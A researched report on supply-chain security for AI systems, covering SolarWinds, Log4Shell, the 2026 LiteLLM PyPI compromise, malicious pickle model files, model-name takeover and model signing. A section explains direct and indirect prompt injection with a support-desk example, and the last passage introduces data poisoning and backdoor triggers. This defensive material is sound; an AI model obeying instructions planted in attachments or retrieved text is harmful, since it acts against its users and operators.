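# Software supply-chain security applied to AI systems: inventories, default-deny rules and accountability

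## What supply-chain security does, and what prompt injection is

Software supply-chain security means protecting a program against the parts that its makers did not write. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, cite a measurement by the software firm Synopsys that open-source components make up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase. Developers fetch these components from public registries, such as PyPI for the Python language, and many bring in further components. AI systems add model weights, datasets, prompts, and tools that somebody else runs.

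A software supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a component the victim chose to trust. Some official definitions are narrower. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, defines the attack as an intruder breaking into a software vendor and planting malicious code in the product before the vendor ships it. That definition leaves out a route that matters a great deal for AI, in which a stranger uploads a poisoned package or a tampered model to a public registry and waits for people to download it.

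### SolarWinds and Log4Shell

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a network-management product called Orion, which many US federal agencies used. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company and put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into a genuine version of Orion, which customers then installed as an ordinary update. The security firm FireEye made the campaign public on 13 December 2020 in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. An estimated 18,000 customers had received the compromised software, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2021). The intruders then compromised nine federal agencies, according to a GAO figure reported in Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

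Log4Shell came a year later and differed in that no attacker had planted the flaw. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to log their activity. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the official US inquiry, traces the flaw to a feature that a community member contributed in 2013 and the Log4j team accepted through its standard process. If a program logged a certain string of text, that feature could make it fetch and run code from a server the attacker chose. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and nobody had a list of which ones. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

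Both events pushed governments towards inventories, but Log4Shell makes the stronger case for them. An inventory of Orion's parts would have listed the infected plugin under its usual name and maker, so it could have helped customers only after the disclosure, when they needed to find out whether they were running an affected release. With Log4Shell, defenders knew exactly what was wrong and lacked only the location of the vulnerable software, which an inventory would have given them. The policy predates Log4Shell, however. President Biden's executive order of May 2021 asked for inventories from companies that sell software to the government, and the first official list of what an inventory must contain followed in July 2021.

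The early evidence was also thin, and in 2022 the argument for inventories rested on their expected benefits. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used software inventories, and none reported having used one to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The board attributed this to inconsistent fields, missing version information and a lack of automation, and recommended better tools.

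### From listing to a named owner

A well-run company applies six practices to a package from a public registry before using it in a product, and each practice catches a different problem.

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable inventory of a piece of software's components and how they depend on each other. The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with seventeen partner agencies. The minimum elements for each component are its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers and dependencies, and now also a hash of the file. The new rules extend to the dependencies of dependencies, whereas the 2021 rules covered only the top layer. When somebody reports a flaw in a component, a company whose SBOM does not list that component should be able to conclude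 that it is unaffected.

An SBOM does not reveal unreported flaws, and its quality depends on the person or tool that compiled it. The rules also let an SBOM leave out files that are not code, though it may include those relevant to security. This is sensible for icons and help pages, but it means that a compliant SBOM for an AI product can omit the prompt file that steers the model. CISA accepts that AI systems may need more fields and refers to separate G7 guidance on them.

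If a project asks the registry for the newest release of a dependency, tomorrow's installation may differ from today's. Pinning fixes the dependency to one exact version or, more strictly, to one exact hash. The hash matters when the registry itself fails. Kalu and Davis describe a 2016 server bug at RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, that could have let someone replace certain packages after they were uploaded. A project that pinned only the version number would have accepted the replacement. Pinning only prevents unnoticed changes, so a project that pins a bad release keeps it and doesn't receive later repairs. A company that had pinned a vulnerable version of Log4j stayed vulnerable until somebody updated the pin.

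When the file arrives, the company can check it against a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash. A matching hash shows that the contents match a reference but not who published them, and an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash printed beside it. With a signature, the producer computes the hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this producer approved exactly this file. Kalu and Davis stress that a signature stays with the file through mirrors, company caches and memory sticks, whereas a registry's access controls apply only at the registry.

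A signature shows who released a file, not that the file is harmless. The standard example is SolarWinds. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes the backdoor in a digitally signed Orion plugin. A customer who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the plugin came from SolarWinds. Signing happens near the end of production, so the signature also covers anything added earlier.

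Build provenance reaches back a little further. Between the source code that a reviewer reads and the file that a customer installs lies a build process, and an attacker who controls that process can add code that no reviewer will see. Provenance is the record of how a file came to be, and an attestation is a signed statement of such a record. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, grades how far a buyer can rely on it:

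- At build level 1 the producer supplies a record of how the file was built and from what. Nothing prevents a false one.
- At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs the record, so a developer cannot simply write it by hand.
- At level 3 the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the steps that a project defines for itself. A compromised build script then has a much harder time forging the record.

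Level 0 provides no such guarantee. These levels help a buyer detect a file that came from source code or a build system other than the one its producer claims. They do not measure the security of the source code. The Log4j flaw was in the official source for eight years, and a level 3 build would have reproduced it.

The company must now decide whether to let the package in. A blocklist admits everything except known bad components. An allowlist names what may enter, and default-deny refuses everything else. AI Engineer's *AI Security*, a guide for people who build AI applications, traces default-deny to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who called it "fail-safe defaults" in 1975 and credited the idea to a suggestion E. Glaser had made ten years earlier. They argued that in a large system somebody will overlook some item. If the system refuses that item, a user soon complains and somebody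 corrects the rule. If the system admits it, nothing looks wrong in normal use, and the mistake can last for years.

Saltzer and Schroeder paired the default-deny rule with "complete mediation", which requires checking every access and treating remembered results of earlier checks with suspicion. An allowlist entry that gives only a package's name admits every later version under that name. Only an entry that includes the hash limits approval to what somebody examined. Even a strict allowlist admits a component that was already bad when it was approved, and any agency that bought Orion would have approved it.

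The last step is to name an owner, the person or organisation that answers for the component's approval, updates, faults and removal. The SBOM provides part of this information, since CISA wants it to list exactly one producer per component, as a possible contact for security problems, and to mark the producer explicitly as "unknown" if nobody can identify it. But the producer is outside the company, and someone inside has to act on the warning. Naming an owner affects what happens after a problem is detected, not whether it is detected. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the organisations that coped best with Log4Shell already understood where they used Log4j and had the staff and procedures to respond.

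Having a named owner does not guarantee that a component is secure either. Log4j had an owner, the Apache Software Foundation, with clear roles for vetting new code. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have found the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers who ran the project lacked the resources for one. A vulnerable release of Log4j could have passed all six practices. Somebody would still have had to read the code knowing what to look for, which is possible only when people can read the component.

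### Written parts and trained parts

AI systems contain a lot of ordinary software. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that companies use in production, covering the stages from data collection to the running model. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing these, and their own dependencies in turn, leads to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. All six practices apply to this code as they do to any other software.

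The other parts vary more. Several belong to agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools.

| Part | What it is | Can a person tell from the file how it will behave? |
|---|---|---|
| Code packages | Libraries that load, train or serve a model | Yes, with effort |
| Configuration | Settings, such as which model to call and what it may access | Yes |
| Prompt files | Standing instructions that an application gives to a model | Partly: the text is plain, the effect depends on the model |
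| Agent skills | Folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task | Partly, for the same reason |
| MCP servers | Programs, often run by third parties, that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol | Only if the operator shows the code that is running |
| Datasets | Examples for training or testing a model | The entries are readable, but rarely all of them |
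| Retrieval documents | Texts that the system looks up while it answers | Partly: the text is plain, the effect depends on the model |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces, including small add-on sets called adapters | No |

Cesarano and Monperrus divide such parts into "symbolic" (or, more plainly, "written") and "trained" ones. The written parts are code, prompts and configuration. People or programs write these as explicit logic or text, so a reviewer can compare a file with an earlier version and ask about any line that changed. The trained parts are weights, which are shaped by data and partly random processes, and nobody can infer from inspection alone what the model will do.

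The division is useful but imperfect. A prompt does nothing until a trained model processes it, and two models may respond to the same sentence differently, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far in counting prompt templates among the parts whose behaviour a reader can infer from their contents. Datasets also fit the division poorly. A person can inspect any single item in a dataset, yet the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples, after developers had already trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on it.

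Hashes also establish less about weights than about ordinary software. A hash will reveal a swapped weights file, as it would any other swapped file. With ordinary software, a sceptic can sometimes also rebuild the program from its source and check whether the two hashes match. Repeating a training run does not produce the same bits, so, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, the hash cannot show that the weights came from the procedure described in their attestation. They add that SLSA cannot represent the ancestry of a typical model, which may descend from several earlier models and datasets belonging to different organisations.

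### Prompt injection

A developer or an operator installs, connects or prepares everything in the table. A model also reads the text its task involves, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, the model follows instructions in that text that conflict with the application's purpose. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022. In 2023 Greshake and collaborators demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive inside content that the application retrieves.

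The following example adds slightly to one in AI Engineer. An assistant at a support desk summarises attachments. In a direct injection, the person making the request tells the assistant to forget the summary and write a poem about the sea. In an indirect injection, the same instruction is inside the attachment, so a staff member who asks for a summary gets a poem. The indirect form is easier to overlook because the request is legitimate and the hostile instruction is in material the assistant was supposed to read. A piece of text can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, which is a related attack. Prompt injection breaks the application's separation between instructions and data, while a jailbreak is meant to get a model past its own restrictions on behaviour.

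The separation is weak because a language model receives its input as one sequence of text. Before each answer, the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attachment, and the model computes its answer from the whole sequence. Markers show where one piece ends and the next begins, but they are part of the sequence too. Training can make a model tend to give more weight to instructions in certain positions, though a suitably worded attachment may still overcome that tendency.

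Databases have a similar problem, but programmers have a firmer solution. If a program pastes a customer's name into a database command, a malicious "name" can contain a command of its own. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately so that the database's parser never executes the name. AI Engineer explains that marking text as data for a language model relies on the model to respect the distinction, with no independent parser to enforce it. Labels, special training and filters for suspicious text lower the success rate of attacks but don't guarantee that they fail.

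In Log4Shell, programs also treated text they were only supposed to record as an instruction. Defenders who could not upgrade in time deleted the specific piece of code that interpreted the text. A language model has no equivalent piece to delete, because the application relies on it to follow written language.

The damage depends on the systems connected to the model. The support assistant can only write text, so the desk loses a summary. If the same assistant could read customer records and send email, the sentence in the attachment might include instructions to do both, and the outcome would depend on whether the code that carries out the model's requests checks them independently.

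### Four questions

Four questions drawn from the practices above apply to a signed package, a weights file and an email from a stranger, even though these are very different things to defend against.

- **Can the part be listed?** A yes means that a defender can record the part, its version and its source before it takes effect, and that the record stays true until somebody deliberately changes the part.
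- **Can it be verified?** This has an easier and a harder version. A hash or signature can settle whether the part is the one its producer released. Whether it is harmless depends on what a reviewer can read or test.
- **Can it be refused by default?** There has to be a point that the part must pass before it has any effect, and at that point a lack of approval has to be enough to stop it. The system must also still be able to do its job with the refusals in place.
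- **Does someone answer for it?** A yes requires a named person or organisation that approved the part, will hear when it fails, and has both the authority and the means to repair or remove it.

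## LiteLLM, 2026: a poisoned package in the AI software stack

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets an application call language models from many providers through one interface. Developers build it into a program or run it as a gateway, a server that handles model requests for a whole company. It needs an access key for every provider it calls, so it usually runs on machines that hold valuable secrets. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports more than 95 million downloads a month. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

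### How the attackers got the means to publish

The attackers, whom researchers identify as the criminal group TeamPCP, began by compromising Trivy on 19 March. Trivy is Aqua Security's tool for scanning software for known weaknesses, and LiteLLM's developers ran it automatically in their build pipeline, the system that tests, packages and publishes each release. Aqua had disclosed an earlier attack on 1 March and then replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. In a statement included in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua conceded that the intruders could have used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials.

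In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses in their own pipeline: it fetched Trivy without pinning it, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived tokens for publishing to PyPI. The malicious Trivy could therefore read a publishing token, which a scanner never needs. Dholakia and Jaff present this as their current understanding, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same explanation.

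### What the releases took, and how an engineer found them

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. Its malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 and included a file of a type that Python runs automatically whenever any Python program starts, so the malware ran even if nothing on the machine used LiteLLM.

The first public warning, FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), describes malware that worked in three stages. It first collected keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and command history. It then encrypted the data and sent it to a domain that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the project. Finally, it tried to install a backdoor on the machine. If it found access to Kubernetes, a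 system for running programs across many machines, it also tried to read every secret stored there and install the backdoor on each of those machines.

The company FutureSearch uses LiteLLM in its product. At 10:58 a plugin in one of its engineers' code editors fetched version 1.82.8. Because of a bug, the malware kept starting Python processes, each of which triggered the same file and started another, until some 11,000 had overwhelmed the engineer's laptop. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces his investigation with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant that first diagnosed a harmless runaway loop. He found the malicious file at 11:40, wrote to PyPI and the maintainers at about noon, and published a warning minutes later. Malware that stole the same data without crashing the machine might have gone undetected for much longer.

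Accounts differ widely on how long the releases were available. The maintainers' advisory, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, and puts PyPI's quarantine of both versions at 11:25. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are better because PyPI carried out the quarantine and FutureSearch's engineer could still download the bad file at 11:58.

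The number of victims is much less certain. Downloads are a poor measure, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly and a downloaded copy of 1.82.7 may never have run its malicious code. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious releases might have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations. However, the security firm SOCRadar (2026) says that figure covers a five-day campaign that began with Trivy, so it is not a count of LiteLLM's victims.

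### Around the build pipeline or through it

Cesarano and Monperrus say that LiteLLM's legitimate build system produced the bad release, and they use the case to show how a compromised pipeline can put valid signatures on malicious code. If they are right, a provenance check would not have caught the release, because the record would have named the correct pipeline.

The evidence suggests that the project's pipeline did not build the malicious versions. The maintainers say in their advisory that the attacker appears to have bypassed the official workflows and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. FutureSearch found neither version among the releases on the project's GitHub page. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, the security firm Endor Labs found that the source code on GitHub did not contain the malicious code. That finding alone would not settle the matter, because an attacker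 can also add code during the build. Help Net Security also mentions that the attackers pushed malicious workflows, but doesn't explain what those workflows did. Still, a stolen token was enough to publish both versions, and nothing public shows that the pipeline built them. The pipeline did leak the token, which may be how the two accounts became confused.

A provenance check could have caught the March releases if two conditions had been met, but neither was. First, genuine releases must carry provenance. PyPI offers this through Trusted Publishers, a scheme in which a project names the workflow that may publish its packages and PyPI gives that workflow a short-lived token. Users can then see whether a release came from the usual workflow. LiteLLM adopted the scheme only after the attack, so its genuine releases in March apparently had no such record either, and a fake release without one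 would not have stood out. Second, the user's installer must refuse packages that lack the expected record. PyPI says only that an unusual release is likely to draw more scrutiny under the scheme.

Seven months later, LiteLLM suffered the kind of attack that Cesarano and Monperrus describe. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 October intruders compromised the release pipeline itself, which then published a malicious version 1.107.0. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the intruders used stolen GitHub login tokens both to push the packages and to approve them. The release would probably have passed a provenance check, because it came from LiteLLM's pipeline.

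### What the other defences would have done

An SBOM would have helped companies respond to the attack, though it would not have prevented any installations. *PYSEC-2026-2*, the advisory in the public vulnerability database OSV, identifies the package in a standard machine-readable form. A company with complete SBOMs could have searched them for the two versions, including in products that had received LiteLLM only through another package.

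Many of the affected machines would not have appeared in any SBOM. An SBOM lists the components of a product, but the FutureSearch engineer's copy of LiteLLM came through an editor plugin, and many other copies probably went to temporary machines that build software and are then deleted. LiteLLM therefore published scripts that search the logs of past build jobs for the two poisoned versions. Even with a complete list of affected machines, each victim still had to work out which credentials those machines could reach and replace them all.

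Pinning would have stopped the attack for anyone who had pinned an earlier version. PyPI compared the rate of bad downloads with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, and estimated that 40 to 50% of installations simply took the latest version. FutureSearch examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have allowed the bad versions:

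| Versions of LiteLLM that the package allowed | Example | Number of packages | Open to the bad versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No limit stated | 283 | Yes |
| Any above a minimum | 1.80 or later | 1,388 | Yes |
| Any below a maximum that was too high | Below 2.0 | 383 | Yes |
| Any below a maximum that was low enough | Below 1.82 | 74 | No |
| One exact version | 1.80.0 | 209 | No |

A developer can override loose limits with a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package in an application, including indirect dependencies. But a lock file protects only the installations that use it. The FutureSearch engineer's project held LiteLLM at version 1.70.4 and was safe, but his editor plugin fetched its dependencies separately and installed the newest versions. Pinning can also protect build tools. If LiteLLM's developers had pinned Trivy to a clean version, the attackers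 would probably not have obtained the token this way.

Pinning a version without its hash left users exposed because PyPI used to accept new files for old releases. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could have added a poisoned file to a version that people had pinned long before. Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, knows of no case where this happened. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old.

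A waiting period, also called a dependency cooldown, applies default-deny to new package versions. The installer rejects any version younger than a set age, such as three days, so that others have time to discover malware. A one-day wait would have been more than enough to block the LiteLLM malware in March. It would also have blocked the malware in telnyx, another package the attackers poisoned, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. The installer uv already supported waiting periods at the time, and PyPI announced a similar setting for pip, the standard installer.

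Waiting delays fixes as well as attacks. PyPI recommends combining it with a scanner for known vulnerabilities, and two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default.

Waiting periods also have a free-rider problem. If everybody had waited three days, no engineer's laptop would have crashed on 24 March. The wait helps only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime. PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan uploads, and reports from trusted members of that group automatically triggered the telnyx quarantine. Waiting periods are therefore a good defence against malware that a scanner can recognise within days, but they would not have helped with the Log4j flaw, which went unnoticed for eight years.

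Blocking outbound traffic would not have stopped the malware from running, but it could have kept the stolen data from leaving. Both versions sent the data to domains that imitated real companies. A blocklist would probably have missed domains that nobody had yet reported, whereas an allowlist would have refused them. An allowlist is practical for a LiteLLM gateway, which mostly needs to reach a known set of model providers, but much harder to use on a developer's laptop, where people visit new sites all day. An attacker can also send data through a service that the allowlist permits, and blocking traffic to the internet does not stop malware from spreading between machines on the company's network.

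### How much ordinary code there is

LiteLLM is one package among thousands in the software that AI systems use. To build their reference stack of 48 projects, Cesarano and Monperrus first listed the jobs this software must do, for example scheduling training runs or storing documents for retrieval. They then used a language model to help list candidate projects for each job, and kept only those that a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, confirmed were used in production. They fixed each project at one released version.

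The 48 projects that developers deliberately choose contain 82.6 million of the stack's roughly 392 million lines of code. The other 309 million, nearly four times as many, are in the 11,508 packages that those projects bring in.

The stack is a composite, so these totals do not give the size of a typical AI product. A real company might use only a handful of the projects, and the selection favours well-documented ones. The number of lines also does not measure risk, since a given product may never run most of them, and the LiteLLM attack needed only one small file.

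The count is too low in other ways. Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace indirect dependencies for projects written in C and C++. They also left out connections that package managers do not record, such as a program's reliance on a GPU driver. Package managers usually do not record a build pipeline's use of a scanner either, so a graph made with the same method could show which projects depend on LiteLLM but would be unlikely to show that LiteLLM's releases depended on Trivy.

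### The four questions for ordinary code

Ordinary code can be listed, provided that the list extends to build tools and developers' machines.

Package code can be verified better than most other parts of an AI system. After the attack, LiteLLM compared earlier published releases with the matching source code on GitHub and found no differences. Anyone can repeat that comparison. Model weights are harder to check this way because a second training run can't be expected to produce identical ones. People can also read code to judge whether it is harmless. The FutureSearch engineer was reading the malicious script within an hour of the crash, but he had a reason to look, and no company will read thousands of packages before installing them.

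Refusal by default works well here because software rarely needs a version that is only hours old. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were unaffected because it used pinned dependencies. They lost nothing by missing the new releases.

It is harder to say who answers for the code. LiteLLM had an active owner, which replaced its credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant security team and released a clean version by 30 March. During the attack, however, the intruders seem to have controlled a maintainer's account. FutureSearch reports that somebody used the owner's account to close the public GitHub discussion of the malware as "not planned", while hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. Users needed someone else with the power to act, and PyPI filled that role. But neither PyPI nor LiteLLM could replace the credentials that the malware had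 stolen from users. Someone inside each affected company had to do that. Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber division, warned that day of further break-ins and extortion attempts in the coming weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

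## Downloaded model weights: what a signature can and cannot vouch for

The engineer who caught the LiteLLM malware could open the malicious file and read what it did. Reading a downloaded model reveals much less, because most of it is weights, often billions of numbers, with a few small settings files. Developers usually download models from Hugging Face, a public hub that hosted 2.7 million of them in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

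Downloaded model weights can do harm in three ways. The file may contain code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. Somebody may have swapped the file, or published it under a name that used to belong to a trusted author. Or the file may be exactly what the author released, but the model may have learned a harmful behaviour in training. Safer file formats keep out most hidden code, and signatures can reveal a swapped file, but nobody has a reliable way to check for harmful learned behaviour yet.

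### Code that runs when a model loads

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file, and for years it was the usual format for models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out when it loads the file. Some instructions import a function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file, which a genuine model may need to rebuild its layers. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker uses the same two steps. The file imports the function that runs operating-system commands, then calls it with a command the attacker wrote, which runs before anyone uses the model.

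Safetensors, a newer format, holds only arrays of numbers and a description of their names, shapes and types. It has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so loading a file doesn't run any code from it. But a model's repository can also contain Python code, which the widely used Transformers library will run if the developer switches on an option called "trust_remote_code". Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, found developers switching it on for models that a public database had flagged as unsafe.

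The danger became widely known in February 2024, when researchers disclosed that roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face contained code that attacked any machine loading them, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount. Pickle has since become much less common among new models. *PickleFuzzer* cites an estimate that 80% of open models used pickle in 2023. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929, or 9.3%. The two samples differ, so these figures don't measure the drop exactly.

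Older models keep the pickle format in circulation. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. These figures may overstate the risk, though. *PickleBall* (2025) counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads from repositories that offer both a pickle and a safetensors version, and many users may have loaded only the safe safetensors file.

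Few of the popular pickle files seem to be malicious. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the files that Qin and colleagues collected, and labelled 21 of them "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected those 21 and another 685 pickle files that had no scan result, and found them all harmless. They did not inspect by hand the 8,838 files labelled "safe" or "caution", and a malicious upload may well be in an obscure repository outside their sample. So their study does not give the rate of malicious models on the hub.

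A much larger number comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who took 16,977 flagged models from a database run by the security firm Protect AI, as of January 2026. This is a count of warnings, and warnings about models are often wrong. Qin and colleagues ran three scanners on 715 files, of which 706 were harmless:

| Scanner | How it decides | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged, among those it scanned |
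|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | A list of dangerous functions | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | Lists of both safe and dangerous functions | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | A short list of safe functions | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The scanners also missed attacks. Earlier researchers had packaged seven files so that a scanner would overlook the pickle data inside but model-loading software would still find it, and none of the scanners could scan them. ModelScan also did not flag two new attacks that Qin and colleagues built. In these, the file alters a lookup table and then uses it to reach a dangerous function without naming it.

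All three scanners classify a file mainly by the names of the functions it imports, but a harmless model and an attack can import the same function. Most of the 21 "unsafe" files were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, which use a general-purpose Python function that is also useful to attackers. Qin and colleagues therefore built DITTO, a scanner that traces how a file would use each function and has a language model classify the relevant steps. On their own collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO missed no attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless files. But an attacker writes some of the text given to the language model, so the scanner could itself be a target for prompt injection.

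A stricter defence applies default-deny while the file loads. PyTorch, the main library for training models, has a restricted loader that runs only the functions on an allowlist. This kind of restriction also blocks some harmless models. PickleBall, a research tool that works this way, blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in its evaluation, including 36 of 51 YOLO models. For a company starting afresh, refusing pickle files altogether is simpler, since about nine in ten popular new repositories contain none.

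### An old name with a new owner

Programs usually request a model by its owner's account name followed by the model's name. If the owner deletes the account, Hugging Face may let somebody else register the same account name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker can register the deleted account's name, create a model with the old model's name, and wait for programs that still request it.

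A similar problem arises when an author moves a model to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, which hides the move from users. If the old account disappears and an attacker registers its name, requests to the old address go to the attacker's model. Unit 42 tried the attack on model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft, which still offered models from abandoned accounts. The researchers registered the names, uploaded models with hidden code, and gained access to the environments where the cloud services ran them.

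The attack worked because the victim's program had never recorded which file it wanted. The attacker didn't need to break into a registry or rely on a misspelled name. Hugging Face stores each repository as a series of commits (saved states), each with an identifier computed from its contents. A developer can prevent this attack by pinning the model, which means requesting it at one exact commit. An attacker who takes over the name can't produce different files with the same identifier, so the request fails and the program stops with an error.

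An error is much better than a hostile model, but it can still take a product offline. A company that depends on a model should therefore keep its own copy and record the hash of every file. If the takeover happened before the company first downloaded the model, the pin points to the attacker's version, so the company also needs some evidence of who published the model.

### How model signing works

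A signature provides that evidence. Large models consist of many files, so signing them one at a time would let an attacker combine genuine weights with a settings file from another release. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, that covers all the files at once:

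1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model works with.
2. It writes a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes this as a list of each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the whole manifest and saves the result in a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
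4. Before loading the model, the user's program computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. If someone has changed a file, verification fails.

The user must also specify whose signature to expect. The format accepts several kinds of key, including ones that a publisher creates without an outside authority, so an attacker can produce a valid signature for a malicious model. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* addresses this by listing the exact identity or certificate fingerprints that users should see for each generation of its Granite models.

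The program that checks signatures also needs to be verified, because users install it from PyPI, the registry that distributed the poisoned LiteLLM package. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends comparing the hash of the program's package with a known one before using it.

Some large publishers now sign their models. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing library in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite language models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. Google has tried a more automatic approach on Kaggle, its hub for data scientists. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that the prototype signs each model during upload with the uploading account's identity and records the event in a public log.

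These signatures establish different facts. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, as its worked example. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but the user still relies on NVIDIA to have obtained the right model from Meta. A Kaggle signature shows which account uploaded the files. If a hub's signatures identified accounts only by name, a stranger who re-registered an abandoned name could sign as its former owner. To prevent this, the hub would have to give the new account a different identity or never reissue names.

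A signature also doesn't protect a user who doesn't check it. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub and found references to 3,757 of the 16,977 flagged models, across 5,040 repositories. Some of these models are innocuous, including the most frequently referenced one, a tiny test model from Hugging Face itself. The researchers found no provenance checks when they analysed recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. Hugging Face's Datasets library can compare a download with its expected checksum, but skips this by default to save time.

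### Why an outsider cannot rebuild a model

A user can't check a signed model by rebuilding it, as is sometimes possible with ordinary software, because two runs of the same training procedure give different weights.

Part of the reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits of every result. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 101. A graphics processor adds many numbers at once, in an order that can vary from run to run. The differences are tiny, but each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, and Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the differences compound over millions of steps. Drivers and other software that the training program relies on can also change the arithmetic.

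PyTorch can force many operations to run in a fixed order, though usually more slowly, and a small training run can then be repeated exactly on identical equipment. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore go a little too far in calling training "inherently non-reproducible". But an outsider rarely has the same equipment and almost never has the same data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that developers declared the training datasets for only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face.

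An attacker can exploit the fact that repeating a training run gives different weights. Suppose intruders control a laboratory's training cluster and use it to produce a model with a harmful behaviour. The cluster signs its usual attestation, just as SolarWinds signed the infected Orion plugin. A sceptic with the right data and a clean cluster repeats the training and gets different weights. An honest run would also have given different weights, so the mismatch is not evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that attestation frameworks such as SLSA only shift the user's trust from the file to whoever signed the statement about it and the machines the signer used.

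### 250 poisoned documents

An attacker may not even need access to the training cluster, because laboratories train language models on enormous amounts of public text and anybody can publish text. Data poisoning means planting examples in that text so that the model learns something its makers did not intend. A common aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

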